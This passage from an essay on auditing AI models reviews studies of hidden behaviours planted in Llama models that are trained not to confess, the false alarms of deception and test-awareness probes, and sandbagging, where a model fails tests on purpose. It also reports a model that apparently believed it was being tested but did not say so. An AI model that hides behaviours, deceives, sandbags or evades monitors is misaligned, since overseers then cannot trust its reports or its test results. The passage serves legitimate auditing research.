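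In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran automated audits on a much larger scale. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, bias against AI regulation or a preference for Russia's interests. Half learned the behaviour from sample conversations, and the others from invented documents that described it. The researchers also used one of two methods to train each model not to confess.

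An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It uses another language model to write many text openings for the target model to continue, so it needs no access to activations. Tools that use activations gave mixed results. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by about 4 points on models trained more strongly against confessing.

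The experiment had two useful controls. One was the agent without any extra tool, and the other was the original Llama, which showed each behaviour less strongly than the trained versions did. But the main results include no audits of a model without a planted behaviour, so they give no false-positive rate. The score doesn't reveal false positives either, because an agent can make nine wrong accusations and still succeed.

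The existing data could partly fill this gap. Each behaviour is present in four models and absent from the other 52. If researchers scored the guesses about each model against the behaviours planted in the others, they would learn how often ten guesses hit a given behaviour by chance. If a tool never reported a behaviour in the 52 models without it, its false-positive rate for that behaviour would probably be below 6%, at least for models made this way. All 52 have some other hidden behaviour, though, so adding a model with none would still be valuable.

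Sheshadri and colleagues note that they did not remove the quirks Llama already had, so an agent could report a real problem even in a model with no planted quirks. A researcher would be wrong to count that report as a false positive.

One tool did produce visible false alarms. It added a direction to the model's activations meant to make its answers more honest. With this direction added, models' answers often included false confessions of misalignment, and the agent spent its time on these false leads. The agent's success rate fell to 22.3%, well below its rate with chat alone.

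The result most favourable to SAEs involved the bias against AI regulation. In one model, the agent found this bias in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with an SAE. The active units concerned AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent questioned the model about AI policy until it revealed the bias. The agent used the units to decide what to ask and got its evidence from the model's answers.

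On their own, the units would have been weak evidence. The tool showed the agent only word positions where a language model judged that the active units shared a theme, which favours sensible-looking output whether or not it relates to the hidden behaviour. The units also came from standard investigation prompts, and asking an AI about itself might activate units for AI governance in the original Llama too. Running the tool on that model would be an easy check.

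Developers also use such tools to audit their own models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic used before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. One language model turns activations into a written description, and another is trained to reconstruct the activations from it. As with SAEs, training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions.

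Some descriptions indicated that Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked their findings with other methods, including different interpretability tools and changes to the prompts. These checks provide stronger support than a plausible description alone, though two tools that respond to the same surface feature of a prompt could agree and both be wrong.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people learn less from reading their output. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

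### False alarms in deception and test-awareness probes

A monitor that runs on every conversation needs a very low false-positive rate, because nearly all conversations are harmless. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents and reported an AUROC of 0.979. When the threshold was set to flag 2% of harmless turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the agent runs that involved falsification. That fell to 18.9% when the threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless turns.

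These figures are less favourable than they look, because the false-positive rate is per turn and the detection rate is per run. If harmless runs had 20 turns each and errors were independent, about a third of them would trigger at least one alarm at the 2% setting. Errors probably cluster within runs, so the actual share should be lower, but an auditor needs to know what it is.

Gemini was the model that had behaved deceptively, but the researchers replayed its runs through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied the probe to that model's activations. The probe may help flag suspicious transcripts, but it provides no evidence about what happened inside Gemini.

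Deception probes can also detect something that merely accompanies lying in their training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on role-play, with Llama 3.3 70B answering factual questions either as a helpful assistant or as a character such as a flat-earther. A probe could succeed at this by recognizing the instructions to play a character, so the paper also tested the probes on true and false answers that both followed the same role-play instructions.

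In a third test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. For example, the model had to put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the options were "(13)" and "[11]". The AUROCs for three of the existing probes and a new one were:

| How the researchers trained the probe | Different instructions | Same instructions | Correct answer breaks the format |
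|---|---|---|---|
| True statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

An AUROC close to zero means the probe nearly always scored the correct answer as less truthful than the wrong one. These probes apparently responded to whether the model had followed instructions. The third probe had passed the test with identical instructions, so passing one control was not enough.

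The new probe's training data included cases in which the true answer broke an instruction, so its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. Its result on role-play is more impressive, but von Klinski and colleagues expect that other confounders remain. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of their tests for known confounders but only 0.171 on role-play with identical instructions.

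Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as its default assistant, because users see the same falsehood whether or not the model is playing a character. One could object that a character who says the Earth is flat isn't lying. A probe designed to detect an intention to deceive might reasonably fail their role-play tests, but that wouldn't justify rating "(13)" as a lie.

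Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, also report false positives on honest answers. The choice of instructions used to train a probe accounted for 70.6% of the variation in probe performance. They recommend a separate probe for each type of deception, which would help most when an auditor knows which type to expect.

Similar problems affect probes for test awareness, which are meant to detect whether a model recognizes that someone is testing it. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chat. She then used a language model to rewrite ordinary requests as benchmark-style questions. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests:

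| | Benchmark questions | Conversational test prompts | Ordinary chat | Ordinary chat in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Probe trained on all four types | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe responded to format. If 20% of the benchmark-style prompts an auditor saw were real tests, an alarm from this probe would raise the probability that a prompt was a test only from 20% to 21%. An alarm from the second probe would raise it to 77%. The standard probe also missed every conversational test prompt, so the lack of an alarm would not have been reassuring either.

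Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the difference between testing and ordinary use, but the probe may have learned another shortcut, recognizing the source of the prompts. The conversational test prompts and the ordinary chats came from different datasets, and a language model had rewritten the fourth group but not the first. A better test would use datasets and rewriting methods that were absent from the probe's training.

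The wording of the training prompts also affects a probe's direction. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that directions from two different wordings of the same concept agreed much less than directions from the same wording on separate halves of the data. Measured differences in test awareness between models may therefore partly reflect the researchers' choice of words. The paper notes that this is a problem with the measurement and does not show that models can't recognize tests.

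### Which control a claim needs

Reports on a model's internals often move from a weak claim to a stronger one without adding evidence. An auditor can ask for a different control for each claim:

| Claim | Control | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The property is encoded in the activations | New examples, random labels, and examples that separate the property from what usually accompanies it | The pattern may come straight from the input |
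| The model learned the structure | The same analysis on random copies, or on a checkpoint or base model from before the relevant training | It may be a leftover that the model no longer uses |
| The model uses the structure | Swaps with a predicted effect on new inputs, and the same search and swaps on a random network | It may serve a different behaviour |
| The structure is responsible for the behaviour | Interventions in the situations where the behaviour occurs, checks on other behaviours, and matched models without the behaviour | Other parts of the model may produce the behaviour as well |

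For the suspected bias against AI regulation, the last claim matters most. If removing the units makes the model discuss regulation fairly and leaves its other answers unchanged, the units probably cause the bias. If the model can no longer discuss regulation at all, the units probably represent the topic, as they would in an unbiased model.

The claims do not always build on one another, because a model can use structure that existed before training, as the small transformers trained on hidden states apparently did. An auditor who wants to know only whether a structure affects the output can skip the second row, but needs it to blame a particular training stage.

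### Mechanisms in models that currently fail

An auditor can also err by dismissing a real mechanism because the model fails at the task. Suppose a model does no better than chance on a test of some dangerous skill, but an auditor finds structure that matches a theory of how to perform it. In most such cases the structure may play no part in the skill, just as GPT-2's circle of months plays no part in calendar arithmetic. But memorized answers could be masking a working rule, training could have stopped shortly before accuracy would have risen, or the test could have used a prompt that didn't elicit the skill.

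The model could also be failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game by Taylor and others in which inputs and outputs alone were not enough to identify sandbagging models. For a sandbagging model, poor test results are weak evidence that the skill is missing, so evidence from inside the model is more valuable than usual.

An auditor can use swaps to test whether the structure is part of a working mechanism. The auditor can also try different prompts or a little fine-tuning on both the suspected model and a comparison model that lacks the structure. If the suspected model improves after far fewer examples, it may already have contained the mechanism.

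Fast learning doesn't prove that the mechanism was already complete, because representations that are useful for many tasks can also speed up learning. This may not matter much to an auditor, since a model that needs only a few examples to acquire a dangerous skill is a concern either way.

How strong the evidence should be depends on what the auditor will do with it. Suppose that missing a dangerous mechanism would be 50 times as bad as running a needless follow-up test. A follow-up is then worthwhile whenever the probability of a mechanism is above 2%. If that probability starts at 20%, the auditor should run the follow-up even after a negative result from the method with a 5% false-positive rate, because the probability is still 2.6%. If delaying the model's release made sense only above 50%, a positive result from that method would justify a delay, but one from the method with an 80%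 false-positive rate would not.
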